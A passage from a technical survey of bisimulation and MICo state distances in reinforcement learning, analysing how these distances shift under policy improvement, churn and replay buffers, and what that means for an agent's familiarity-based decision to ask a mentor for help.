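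Adopting b only in x causes a milder error. The distance from y to x is now 5, although the agent acts in y as it did before. If the agent compares y only with x, it gets a false alarm. Keeping y in the record would prevent this under the π-bisimulation metric, where every state is at distance zero from itself.

The distance from y to h shows another gap in the argument. If the agent takes b in both x and y, y is at distance zero from h, since the agent will receive no reward from either y or h. An agent with h in its record would find y perfectly familiar and correctly expect no reward. A low score is therefore a reason to act alone only if the policy does well in the known state. Plaut and colleagues' asking rule addresses this by comparing the present state only with states where the mentor chose the proposed action.

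### Improvement can also bring states together

The table might suggest that improvement mostly reveals hidden differences, so that an agent could be safe by treating every old distance as too small. Two identical states show the opposite. In both w and w′, action a pays 1, action b pays 0, and both actions leave the agent where it is. The policy happens to take a in w and b in w′. Their distance satisfies

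d(w, w′) = 1 + 0.9 · d(w, w′)

which gives 10, the largest distance possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. As with x and its copy x′, this is a false alarm.

One round of greedy improvement reduces the policy-dependent distance between w and w′ to 0. Under the old policy, w′ is worth 0, so taking a there once is worth 1 and taking b is worth 0. The agent therefore switches to a, which makes both states worth 10. The environment has not changed, and the worst-case distance between the two states is 0 throughout.

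Castro and colleagues point out that a policy can also hide a real difference by balancing the actions. Suppose the agent picks a and b equally often in w, for an expected reward of 0.5, while in another state both actions pay 0.5 and lead back to that same state. The expected rewards are equal at every step, so the π-bisimulation metric and the MICo distance between the two states are both 0. Greedy improvement then chooses a in w, which raises the value of w from 5 to 10, while the other state's value stays at 5. Both distances rise from 0 to 5.

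In this case the agent may have tried both actions many times in both states, so missing experience can't fully explain why closeness is misleading. Averaging over the policy's actions discards information the agent already has.

Improving the policy can therefore move distances in either direction. In the four-state example, when the agent adopts b in x, the distance from x to g falls from 5 to 1, while the distance from x to h rises from 5 to 9. Multiplying all the old distances by the same factor would not correct for this, and it would leave any distance of zero at zero.

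### A policy that earns nothing

The most extreme case of misleading closeness comes from a policy that earns nothing anywhere. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that the policy's own rewards limit every π-bisimulation distance. In 2023, Liao, Zhang and Yu, in *Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stated the same limit for the MICo distance as well. If Δ is the largest difference in expected reward R^π between any two states, then for all states s and t

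d^π(s, t) ≤ Δ/(1 − γ)

To prove the bound, let D be the largest distance between any two states. The second term in the definition of either distance is γ times an average of distances between next states, and this average cannot exceed D. So D ≤ Δ + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ Δ/(1 − γ). Under "always a", Δ is 1 and the bound is 10, which is the distance between g and h.

If the policy earns no reward in any state, Δ is 0, and so is every distance, whatever the environment is like. Liao and colleagues note that this could happen early in training, when the policy may perform badly everywhere. A familiarity score based on such a distance would be 0 in every state, including states the agent has never visited, so the agent would not ask for help when it has learned least.

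The collapse doesn't require rewards of exactly zero. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 1, no state can trigger a request for help if the policy's expected rewards differ by at most 0.1 between states. A policy that earns 1 in every state causes the same collapse as one that earns 0, because the distances depend on differences in reward rather than its level.

A variant of the four-state example shows how long the effect can last. The transitions are as before, but the only reward is 1 for taking b in g. Under "always a", all distances are 0, even between g and h. The first round of greedy improvement switches the action in g to b. This moves g to a distance of 10 from the other states, but x and y remain at distance 0, although the agent can reach the reward from x and not from y. Only the second round switches the action in x to b, and the distance between x and y then rises to 9. The worst-case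 distance between them is 9 throughout.

Rare rewards have a similar effect on average. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong consider pairs of states drawn independently from the policy's stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance between such pairs is the average difference in their rewards divided by 1 − γ. For the MICo distance, this also holds with random transitions, because the two states remain independent draws from the stationary distribution after each takes a step. If a policy receives a reward of 1 on 1% of steps and 0 otherwise, the average difference in reward is about 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the average distance is then about 0.2, out of a maximum of 10.

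Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also tested how rare rewards affect learned distances. In Cartpole, a simulated pole-balancing task, they shrank the range of angles that earns a reward to 1% of its usual size. They then ran Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that trains a state representation to match the π-bisimulation metric. DBC did poorly, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that uses no behavioural metric, solved the task.

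However, in this failure the distances grew out of control instead of collapsing, because nothing stopped DBC's learned transition model from predicting next states that were further and further apart. Limiting the size of the representation brought performance up to the level of SAC. The results on Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley before it receives any substantial reward, fit a collapse better. Every method without an extra reward for exploration stayed near zero. But SAC was among them, so a lack of exploration could explain the result without any fault in the metric. The mathematical argument for collapse is therefore much stronger than the experimental evidence that collapse stops agents from learning.

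Their remedies for collapse are an extra reward for reaching states that the agent's model predicts badly, and a training task that requires the representation to contain enough information to tell which action led from one state to the next. Both help keep states apart when ordinary rewards are rare. But the distance then includes differences in the extra reward, which shrinks as the model's predictions improve. The distance therefore changes even if the policy stays the same, and so does any familiarity score based on it.

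Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information that seems irrelevant to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not seen. The difference between x and y seems irrelevant in this way under the policy "always a", so a representation trained on that policy would drop it.

### Do poor policies put states in the wrong place?

Collapse requires a policy that earns nearly the same everywhere, but Liao and colleagues have a more general objection. Researchers usually present the value bound as an advantage, but it also sets a minimum distance between states. If two states have very different values under a poor policy, they must be far apart, even if their optimal values are almost the same. In an extreme example, w and w′ both have an optimal value of 10 but start at distance 10.

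When the distance shapes the representation, this error can sustain itself. The agent learns its policy from the representation, so misplaced states make the optimal policy harder to find, and a poor policy keeps those states misplaced. Liao and colleagues argue that this can slow learning or leave the agent with a policy that only large changes could improve. The false alarms from such a distance would tend to last longest where the policy is worst.

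The argument concerns states that end up too far apart. The same reasoning extends to states that end up too close together, which are the greater danger for an agent deciding whether to ask for help. The optimal values of x and y are 9 and 5, but their values under "always a" are equal, so the lower bound on their distance is zero and the distance itself can be zero.

To test whether policy dependence matters in practice, Liao and colleagues ran eight simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per task. They tested both a plain background and one showing unrelated videos. MICo brought no clear improvement over SAC and did slightly worse with the plain background. DBC did worse than SAC overall, although it did very well at one task, spinning an object with a robotic finger. Liao and colleagues attribute the uneven results to differences in how the policy develops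 on each task, which affect the metric.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The scores measure how much reward the agents collected, not whether the distances between states were right. DBC also has to learn a transition model, which Liao and colleagues say is harder with changing videos in the background. Removing the policy from the distance wasn't enough by itself to produce good scores, since one version of their policy-independent metric also performed poorly.

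A more basic reply to the objection is that the distance correctly describes what will happen under its own policy. If the policy takes a in w and b in w′, the agent will receive 1 forever in one state and 0 forever in the other, so the distance between them should be large. Liao and colleagues concede that both distances are "good enough" when the policy is fixed, as in policy evaluation. The distance is wrong only when applied to a different policy, so the natural solution is to estimate it again whenever the policy changes.

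### Estimating the distance again after each change

Kemertas and Jepson analyse a version of their state-merging algorithm that does this. After every change of policy, it sets all distances to zero and applies the π-bisimulation equation n times for the new policy, before merging states into groups of radius at most ε. They do not assume that the policy gets better every time, which earlier work by Zhang and colleagues did. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policies settle on a final one, its value in any state falls short of the optimum by at most

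δ/(1 − γ) + 2γ · (2ε + γⁿ/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ)²

The second term covers errors from merging states and from stopping the distance computation after n rounds. The number δ measures the error in the improvement step as the most that the new policy can lose in any state, compared with the best action given the estimated values.

The four-state example shows how much depends on δ. Suppose the distances are exact and the algorithm merges only states at distance zero. Under "always a" it merges x and y, which causes no evaluation error because both have value 5. If the improvement step then treats x and y separately and uses the true transitions, it switches to b in x and keeps a in y. Then δ is 0, the distance between x and y under the new policy is 5, and the algorithm has found the optimal policy.

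If the improvement step instead treats x and y as one merged state, it must choose the same action for both. The merged state's transitions are a weighted average of those from x and y. If x has weight p, then b leads to g with probability p and is worth 9p, while a is worth 5. The agent therefore takes b in both states whenever p is above 5/9. An agent that has tried b only in x gives x all the weight.

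Taking b in y loses 5 compared with a, so δ is 5 and the bound on the total loss is 50. This bound is uninformative because no state in the example is worth more than 10. If p is below 5/9, the agent keeps a in both states, so it stays out of h but misses the improvement in x, and δ is 4. In both cases, the distance was correct for the old policy. Merging the two states was safe for evaluating that policy, but using the merged state to choose a new policy caused the loss.

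In their experiments, Kemertas and Jepson keep this error small by design. They compute the greedy policy from the true environment and add noise to it, with δ no larger than 0.1. The results show that policies and distances can improve together when the improvement step is nearly correct in every state, but not what happens when an agent copies an action to a state where it has never tried it.

Re-estimating the distance also takes time, and an unfinished estimate is too low. Under the policy that takes b in both x and y, the distance between them is 9, but an estimate that starts from zero is 0 after one round, 4.2 after 7 and 8.5 after 28. Kemertas and Jepson tried 1, 7 and 28 rounds per policy change, and the version that starts from zero failed with too few rounds. If an agent asks for help when the distance exceeds a threshold, stopping early would make states look more familiar than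 they are.

For the distance to help the agent decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent also has to estimate it before acting, and for the policy it is considering. If it adopts b in y, acts and only then updates the distance, it will already be in h. With an estimate made beforehand, the original argument holds again, with the new policy replacing π in every step. For the policy that takes b in both states, the distance between x and y is 9, so the agent would ask at any threshold below 9. But computing this distance requires knowing where b leads from y, which the agent has never observed.

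Kemertas and Jepson prove that a small change of policy moves the distances only slightly, so an agent could avoid some of this work. But greedy improvement can replace an action completely in a single step, so the change may not be small.

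## How far the distance can move when the policy moves

An agent that changes its policy can recompute every distance or keep the old ones and allow for some error. Keeping them makes sense only if there is a bound on how far the true distances can have moved. Kemertas and Jepson prove such a bound for the π-bisimulation metric. Their bound depends on how much the policy has changed in the state where it changed most.

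### The bound and its proof

The total variation distance measures how much the policy changes in a single state. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, which equals the probability that moves from some actions to others. The total variation distance is 0.1 if the agent goes from always taking a to taking b 10% of the time, and 1 if a deterministic policy switches to another action.

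Let D be the largest total variation distance between two policies π and π′ in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for all states s and t

|d^π(s, t) − d^π′(s, t)| ≤ 2c_R/(1 − c_T)² · D^(1/p)

Here c_R is the weight on the difference in rewards and c_T the weight on the future. The definition used so far has c_R = 1 and c_T = γ. The order of the Wasserstein distance is p ≥ 1, which means the distance is the p-th root of the expected p-th power of the distance between paired states, minimized over couplings. With p = 1 this is the smallest expected distance, and the bound becomes 2D/(1 − γ)².

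The proof for p = 1 adds up three ways in which a change of policy affects the equation that defines the metric:

1. The expected reward in any state changes by at most D, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The difference in reward between s and t therefore changes by at most 2D.
2. The next-state distribution from any state also changes by at most D in total variation, since the agent acts differently with probability at most D. No two states are more than 1/(1 − γ) apart, so the Wasserstein distance between the old and new next-state distributions is at most D/(1 − γ). This applies to both s and t, which adds up to 2D/(1 − γ).
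3. The distances that serve as the cost of transport have changed too. If M is the largest change in any distance, this adds at most M.

Together these give M ≤ 2D + γ · (2D/(1 − γ) + M). The terms with D sum to 2D/(1 − γ), so solving for M gives M ≤ 2D/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single changed action can take the agent as far away as possible, and the other because the agent can act differently again at every later step.

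A higher order p weakens the bound, because moving a small probability D over a long distance then contributes D^(1/p) times that distance. The DBC algorithm uses p = 2, for which the distance between two normal distributions has a simple formula. With p = 2, a policy change of 0.01 enters the bound as 0.1.

The same bound holds for the MICo distance, but it needs a slightly different argument. The second step of the lemma's proof requires identical next-state distributions to be at distance zero, whereas under MICo, independent draws from the same distribution can be a positive distance apart. Instead, the joint distribution of two independently drawn next states changes by at most 2D in total variation, and no distance exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the expected distance between the two states changes by at most 2D/(1 − γ). The rest of the proof is the same.

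### How small the change has to be

Two distances between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) cannot differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if D is below (1 − γ)/2. This limit is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. With p = 2, the limits shrink to 0.0025 and 0.000025. Kemertas and Jepson give a slightly tighter version for orders above 1, which raises the limit at γ = 0.9 from 0.0025 to about 0.003.

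Greedy improvement far exceeds these limits. If it switches the action in even one state, D is 1 and the bound at γ = 0.9 is 200, although no distance exceeds 10. D does not depend on how many states the policy changed in, or on whether the change had any effect. In state g of the four-state example, both actions give a reward of 1 and stay in g. Switching from a to b there leaves every distance unchanged, but D is still 1.

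For gradual changes the bound is much closer to the truth. Suppose the agent takes b with probability ε in both x and y. The best coupling lets both copies take the same action. They both stay with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε they move to g and h, which are 10 apart:

d(x, y) = 0.9 · ((1 − ε) · d(x, y) + ε · 10)

Solving this gives d(x, y) = 9ε/(0.1 + 0.9ε), which is also the MICo distance. Under "always a" the distance is 0, so this value is also the change in distance. The table shows this change and the largest change the bound allows.

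| Share of b (ε) | Distance from x to y | Bound on the change (200ε) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.43 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 2 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 20 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 9 | 200 |

The distance rises steeply at first and reaches half of its final value when ε is 9%. As long as the agent stays in x or y, it faces the same choice at every step, so a small chance of taking b adds up. The rise is even steeper with γ = 0.99, where taking b 1% of the time puts x and y about 50 apart and the final distance is 99.

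Near ε = 0 the distance grows as 90ε, so the bound is about 2.2 times too large. The proof allows for a change of 20ε per step, with 2ε from rewards and 18ε from next states. In the example, the rewards in x and y fall by the same amount, so their difference stays at 0. The moves from x to g and from y to h each cover a distance of 5 instead of 10, and together they contribute 9ε. The example therefore shows that, at this discount factor, the constant 200 in a bound proportional to D cannot be reduced below 90.

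A small change in the distance doesn't rule out an irreversible error if an agent repeatedly takes a small risk. For example, an agent could use the bound as a safety margin and ask for help when the distance exceeds 1. If the old distance is 0, it can then change its policy by up to 0.005 in every state without recomputing anything. At ε = 0.5%, the distance is only 0.43, so the agent acts alone in y. But it takes b there once every 200 steps on average, and after 138 steps it has an even chance of being stuck in h. The distance stays small because discounting gives little weight to events so far ahead.

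### The local rate of change

A derivative would show how fast the distance changes in a particular MDP, whereas a bound that covers every MDP has to allow for the worst one. In the example, the distance changes at a rate of 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9ε)² per unit of ε, which is 90 at ε = 0, about 25 at ε = 0.1 and 0.9 at ε = 1.

Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, derive an exact formula for a closely related derivative. They treat the metric as a distance between two Markov chains. One is a fixed target, such as an expert's behaviour, and the other has parameters that a learning algorithm can adjust. Their method finds the way to run the two chains side by side that keeps them closest together, where neither chain's next move may depend on the other's future. This is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and constraints. The parameters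 affect the program only through how often the second chain makes each transition.

By the envelope theorem, small changes to the optimal coupling have no first-order effect on the objective. One can therefore hold the solution fixed and differentiate only the transition frequencies, which takes little computation once the distance is known.

The formula does not directly give the rate at which d^π(x, y) changes, for two reasons. The chains that start in x and y both follow the agent's policy, so both change when the policy does. The expected rewards can also change, whereas Calo and colleagues keep the cost function for pairing two states fixed. At ε = 0, the changed transitions from x and from y each contribute 45 to the rate of 90, and the changes in reward cancel, so differentiating only one chain would give half the rate. If the policy changed only in y, the transitions would contribute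 45 and the rewards another 5.

A fuller formula could include these terms, but the derivative may still not exist for pairs at distance zero, which are the most alike under a familiarity score. Suppose two states give no immediate reward. The first leads to g with probability p and otherwise to h, and the second leads to each with probability ½. Their π-bisimulation distance is 9 · |p − ½|. At p = ½ the distance is zero and rises at a rate of 9 in both directions, so it has no derivative there. More generally, a distance cannot be negative, so the derivative at distance zero is either zero or undefined wherever the policy can move in both directions.

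Untried actions cause a different problem. When the adjustable chain comes from a policy in an MDP, Calo and colleagues estimate the gradient from transitions that the policy produces, and "always a" never produces a transition under b. Policy networks often use a softmax, which turns scores into positive probabilities. The derivative with respect to the score for b is then the rate above multiplied by ε(1 − ε). If the agent takes b once in 10,000 steps, this derivative is about 0.009, although the rate per unit of ε is still about 90. The gradient is close to zero because the agent rarely takes b, regardless of b's effect.

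Even an exact rate is accurate only for small changes in the policy. Extrapolating the initial rate of 90 to a complete switch from a to b predicts a distance of 90, but the true distance is 9.

Stopping the distance computation early biases the gradient, and memory use restricts the method to chains of at most a few hundred states. The experiments used between 5 and 25 states. In one, the method moved the drift of a random-walk model from −2 to close to the true value of 1.5. The experiments tested fitting models and imitating experts, but did not track the distance between two states as a policy improves. For tracking that distance, the derivative is most useful in a small, known MDP, for actions that the agent already takes some of the time.

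### Policy iteration with small steps

Kemertas and Jepson use the bound to improve their state-merging algorithm. The basic version, described earlier, computes the distances from zero after every change of policy, which wastes work when the policy has hardly moved. The second version differs in two ways:

- It starts each distance computation from the distances for the previous policy.
- In every state, the new policy follows the greedy policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise.

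When the policy changes by at most α in any state, the old distances are a good starting point for computing the new ones. Their error for the new policy is at most their error for the old policy plus the change in the true distances. Applying the equation n times shrinks this error.

The guarantee given earlier applied to policies that settle on a final one. Kemertas and Jepson note that this is uncommon unless the approximation errors are extremely small. If the policies keep changing, their loss compared with the optimal policy eventually stays below

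δ/(1 − γ)² + 2γ · (2r + κ · c_n)/(1 − γ)³

As before, δ is the error in the greedy step. The merging radius is now r, since ε stands for the share of b. The term c_n = γⁿ/(1 − γ) bounds the error that remains after n rounds starting from zero, and κ is the step size α divided by the largest step the theorem allows. The basic version has the same bound with κ = 1. Small steps therefore reduce the error from unfinished distance computations, but not the errors from merging states or from the greedy step.

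The largest allowed step at p = 1 is (1 − (1 + γ) · c_n) · (1 − γ)/2. It stays below (1 − γ)/2 for any number of rounds, and the bound on the distances is informative only below that same limit. At γ = 0.9, the theorem needs at least 28 rounds per policy change. The largest allowed step is about 0.0003 with 28 rounds and about 0.045 with 50.

Small steps also slow down learning. Apart from the error terms, each policy change multiplies the gap to the optimum by at most 1 − α(1 − γ). Halving the gap takes up to 7 changes with full greedy steps, about 440 with α = 0.016, and about 25,000 with α = 0.0003.

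### The experiments

Kemertas and Jepson tested both versions on the artificial MDPs described earlier (200 states in 20 groups), with γ = 0.9. In the first environment, one action moves the agent forward to the next group and the other sends it back to the first. The only reward is 1 for taking the forward action in the last group, where the agent can then stay. In the second environment, the forward action is the same, but the other action keeps the agent where it is, and the reward for moving forward grows from group to group. The agent initially chooses each action with equal probability.

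Each result is an average over 10 runs. Every run draws new probabilities for landing on the individual states within a group, but all runs reduce to the same 20-group problem. The runs therefore test sensitivity to these probabilities more than they test different problems. However, Kemertas and Jepson report similar results for a third kind of MDP.

Smaller steps slowed improvement but made the policies oscillate less and brought the distances closer to the true differences in value. All the tested step sizes below 1 recovered the 20 groups or came close. With full greedy steps, the division into groups kept changing and never became optimal. The best compromise was a step size that began at 1 and shrank to a minimum of 0.016 over about 180 policy changes. Starting from the previous distances worked even with a single round per policy change, which was too few for the basic version. The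 results of this comparison were qualitatively the same at γ = 0.99.

These results support the idea that the distance is easier to track when the policy changes slowly, but they are weaker evidence for the guarantee itself. With 28 rounds, a step of 1.6% is more than 50 times larger than the theorem allows, and most runs used Sinkhorn distances, while the theorem requires the exact Wasserstein distance. The bounds are also very loose. With the settings for the first environment (δ = 0.1, r = 0.1 and 28 rounds), the basic version's bound on the loss is about 1,300, and small steps cannot bring it below 370, although no policy can lose more than 10. Kemertas and Jepson acknowledge that such bounds can be conservative and use them mainly to predict which settings will work better.

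### What the guarantee assumes about y

The four-state example is consistent with these theorems, even though copying b from x to y leads to disaster. The theorems assume that the greedy step is nearly correct in every true state, including those the algorithm has merged. To satisfy this assumption in y, the algorithm has to compare a with b, which requires knowing that b leads to h.

Kemertas and Jepson describe the greedy step in practical algorithms as an exact choice for the merged states, which the algorithm then carries over to the real states with some error δ. In the example, all the risk comes from carrying the choice over. Taking b in y gives δ = 5, which makes the first term of the bound for unsettled policies 500, so the guarantee still holds but is too loose to be useful. That term is below 10 only if the greedy step loses less than 0.1 in every state.

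Small policy steps offer some protection against this error if the agent can recover from it. Suppose the agent merges x and y and moves 1% of the way towards taking b in both. Their distance rises from 0 to 0.83. With a merging radius of 0.1, the algorithm no longer merges them, and the next greedy step can restore a in y long before b becomes the agent's usual action.

But the computed distance rises to 0.83 only if the agent knows where b leads from y. If it has to learn this by trying b, it will spend about 100 steps in y on average before it does, and by then it is in h. Small steps delay the error, but the agent gets no earlier warning of it. The experiments could not show this because neither environment contains a trap like h.

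### How quickly policies change in practice

Policies learned by neural networks seldom stay within such narrow limits. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates action values with a neural network and takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report that in a typical DQN run on Atari video games, the greedy action changed in about 10% of states after a single update of the network. They call this rapid change "policy churn".

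Schaul and colleagues compared the current network with a copy that was one update old, on states from the agent's stored experience. Averaged across 15 games, the two networks chose different actions in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and about 6% for R2D2, an agent with a larger network and a memory. Most researchers had expected much slower change. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

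Over the 10 million updates of a full training run, this adds up to about a million action changes per state. Standard policy iteration with exact tables on small problems needed only about one per state in total.

Little of this change seems to be improvement, since the policy still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when performance had levelled off. The churn seems to come from the way deep networks generalize, because it fell sharply when a linear function replaced most of the network's learning. An update for one batch of states also shifts the value estimates for others, and where two actions have similar estimates, a small shift can change which one ranks higher. Actions with identical effects do not explain the churn, and neither do changes in the training data, since churn continued when the data stayed fixed.

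Schaul and colleagues measure the change in each state by the total variation distance, as the lemma does, but they average it over states, so their figure of 0.09 cannot be used as D. For greedy policies, an average of 0.09 means that the total variation distance is 1 in 9% of the states and 0 in the rest, so the lemma's bound is 200 at γ = 0.9 after a single update. The state distances probably move much less than this, but the movement need not be negligible. If the changed states were scattered at random and made up 10% of the total, a run of ten steps would avoid all of them only about 35% of the time.

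Distances can also change while performance stays the same. Suppose that b in y gave no reward and led to a state that gives a reward of 5/9 on every step. Both actions in y would then be worth exactly 5, and a tiny change in the estimates could switch the agent between them. Under "always a", the distance between x and y would still be 0. If the agent switched to b in y, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.56 ≈ 1, because the rewards would arrive in a different pattern. A familiarity score near its threshold could go up and down like this while the agent played equally well. It is unknown how often this happens, because the study recorded changes of action and not behavioural distances.

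### Reducing churn

Churn can be useful in value-based agents. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN often learned well without deliberately random actions, because the changing policy varied the agent's behaviour enough. When they also removed most of the churn from its behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

Later work treats churn mainly as a source of instability. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) argue that unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy reinforce each other. A shifted value estimate pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the altered policy then distorts the next value estimates. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each update and penalizes changes in the network's outputs on that batch.

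CHAIN clearly reduced the share of states where the greedy action changed when DoubleDQN was trained on a simplified version of Atari Breakout. It also improved scores across the simplified Atari games. CHAIN helped several other algorithms too, but not in every case. When agents learned from fixed datasets of maze navigation, penalizing policy changes raised the average score on five of six datasets and lowered it on the sixth.

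Tang and Berseth also point out a weakness in algorithms designed to limit their policy steps. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) discourages large steps by clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, commonly at 20%. If every ratio stayed within that range, D would be at most 0.1, which is already twice the limit below which the lemma gives a useful bound at γ = 0.9. But PPO applies the clipping only to states in the current training batch, so the policy can move further in other states undetected.

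CHAIN reduces this movement, and PPO performed better with it in most of the tested tasks. However, CHAIN lowers the average movement over sampled states without capping it in any single state. It also draws its second batch from data the agent has collected, so it does not directly constrain the policy in states the agent has never visited. If y is one of those states, an update based on x can change the action in y, and neither safeguard would detect the change.

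## Which policy a learned distance describes

The distances so far were exact, and each was defined for a specified policy. In large problems, the policy keeps changing while a neural network learns the distance, mostly from transitions that earlier versions of the policy produced. The learned distance then describes the behaviour in those transitions, which can differ from both the old policy and the new one.

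### The MICo loss

Castro and colleagues add the MICo distance to an agent's usual training as an extra loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. The network turns each state s into a list of numbers φ(s), its embedding, and predicts action values from that. The distance part of an update has three steps:

1. The agent draws two transitions from its replay buffer, a store of its last million transitions. One leads from s to s′ with reward r, and the other from t to t′ with reward q.
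2. A delayed copy of the network gives a distance between s′ and t′. The target for the distance between s and t is |r − q| + γ · U_copy(s′, t′).
3. The current network computes its own distance between s and t from their embeddings, and the update moves this distance towards the target.

The delayed copy keeps the targets fixed between updates. In the Atari experiments, the agent replaces the copy with the current network every 8,000 steps, and in that time training can complete at most one round of the iteration that computes the exact distance. At γ = 0.99, halving the remaining error takes 69 rounds, or about 550,000 steps, even if the policy never changes.

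The network reads the distance off the embeddings with the formula

U(s, t) = ½ · (|φ(s)|² + |φ(t)|²) + β · θ(s, t)

where |φ(s)| is the length of the embedding and θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The angle between a state and itself is zero, so the squared length serves as the self-distance and the angle term as the reduced MICo distance. In the main experiments β is 0.1. Because an angle is at most π, the reduced distance cannot exceed 0.31, whereas the exact value for g and h in the four-state example is 10. To fit a distance of 10, the network would have to lengthen the embeddings of g and h, which gives them self-distances they should not have. A threshold in units of reward would mean little on this scale.

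### A mixture of past policies

The loss uses the states and rewards of each transition but not the action. For a given pair of states, the best-fitting distance is the average target over all stored transitions from those states. Let μ(a|s) be the share of action a among the stored transitions from s. If rewards depend only on the state, averaging the targets gives the MICo equation with μ in place of π. A table of distances would therefore converge to the MICo distance for μ, the mixture of policies that filled the buffer, and a network approximates that distance.

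The agent updates its network every four steps, so a full buffer can span 250,000 versions of the network. The greedy action can change a lot in a single update, so these versions may behave quite differently. Each policy's weight at a state is also proportional to how often it visited that state, so an old policy that spent a long time there can outweigh a newer one.

In the four-state example, suppose the agent restarts every nine steps, in x or y with equal probability. Its buffer is full of transitions from "always a" when it switches to "always b", and it continues until half of the buffer comes from each policy. An old episode that started in x contributed nine transitions from x, all with action a. A new one contributes one transition from x, with action b, then eight from g. Episodes that start in y follow the same pattern. The stored actions in x and y are therefore 90% a and 10%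 b.

For this mixture, the MICo distance between x and y is about 4.7, compared with 0 under the old policy and 9 under the new one. This estimate describes a policy that takes b 10% of the time, which the agent has never followed. A buffer of a million transitions holds this mixture half a million steps after the switch. The distance reaches 8.2 only when the agent has replaced 90% of the buffer.

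This problem affects the value estimates in the same network less. A DQN agent learns the value of the stored action, and its target uses the next action with the highest current value estimate, whatever the agent actually did next. Castro and colleagues compute both losses on the same batch of transitions, so the agent can learn the values of a new policy together with distances for a mixture of old ones.

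### Sampled rewards

The sampled update is correct only if rewards depend on the state alone. The 90/10 buffer breaks this condition in the same way the 10% policy did, so the estimated distance between x and y again rises from 4.74 to 5.07.

Replay causes this error even if every policy that filled the buffer is deterministic. The reward in x is constant under each policy (0.5 under "always a", 0 under "always b"), so each policy satisfies the condition on its own. When the buffer contains transitions from both, the reward in x varies from sample to sample.

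The error can only make states look less alike, because the average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference of the averages. It can therefore make a familiar state look new, but not the reverse. For x and y, the error cancels out of the reduced distance because it raises both self-distances by the same 0.33.

The error is sometimes useful. When the policy chose both actions equally often in the earlier state w, the exact distance from w to a state that always gives a reward of 0.5 was 0, even though the two states differ. With a buffer that contains both actions equally often, the sampled update separates them, giving a MICo distance of 5 and a reduced distance of 2.5.

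### DBC and SimSR

Other methods compute their targets differently but depend on the buffer in the same way. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced the DBC algorithm mentioned earlier. DBC trains a model that takes an embedding and an action and predicts a normal distribution over the next embedding. The target for two stored transitions is the difference in their rewards plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the model's two predictions. The embeddings in the target come from the current network, so DBC has no delayed copy of the distance. However, the model receives the stored actions, so the evaluated policy is again the mixture in the buffer.

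DBC's target also differs from the π-bisimulation metric, which averages over the policy's actions in each state before comparing the states. DBC compares one randomly chosen pair of stored actions at a time, then averages the results. Its Wasserstein distance uses the best coupling of the environment's randomness, but the actions are still drawn independently, as in MICo. The environment in the four-state example has no randomness, so an exact solution of the DBC loss would also place x and y 5.07 apart.

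The two distances can differ even for two images of the same state. Suppose the agent records x at noon and at dusk, the light stays the same throughout an episode, and the agent took action a in 90% of each set of recordings and b in 10%. The π-bisimulation distance between the two versions of x is 0, but training with the DBC loss would place them 2.06 apart. An agent that knew x only at noon could then ask for help at dusk because its past actions varied.

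Zhang and colleagues call their target a "π∗-bisimulation metric", the metric for the optimal policy, and prove that it exists as a fixed point if the policy continuously improves. They argue that the policy converges to an optimal one and that every fixed policy has its own metric. They acknowledge that distances can rise or fall during training. For x and y, the theorem covers the final distance of 5, but not the distances during training or the effect of old transitions in the buffer.

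One result bounds the loss in optimal value from merging states that are close under the metric for the optimal policy, but its proof relies on a theorem about the worst-case metric. In Castro's earlier example, where the good action is a in one state and b in the other, the optimal policy earns the same in both, so their distance is 0 and the bound allows no loss. Merging the two states and averaging their rewards halves the optimal value, so the metric for the optimal policy does not provide the worst-case metric's guarantee.

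*SimSR* (Zang, Li and Wang, 2021) uses the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Its target is the reward difference plus γ times the cosine distance between the next states. SimSR encodes the target with a moving average of recent networks instead of a copy that changes every few thousand steps. The next states come either from the buffer or from a model that receives the stored actions, so both versions evaluate the mixture of policies that filled the buffer.

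Zang and colleagues prove that the SimSR update has the same fixed point as MICo, but SimSR's cosine distance can only approximate that fixed point here. A cosine distance is never above 2, and the MICo distance between g and h is 10. A cosine distance is also always zero from a state to itself, whereas the MICo self-distance of x under the 10% policy is 1.73, and rescaling the rewards would not make it zero.

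### Correcting for old transitions

Castro and colleagues point out that the MICo distance is a value function for pairs of states, so one could apply standard off-policy corrections, which estimate one policy's value from another policy's data. The usual correction weights each sample by the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the action's probability under the policy that produced the data. A distance involves two states, so the weight of a pair is the product of two such ratios.

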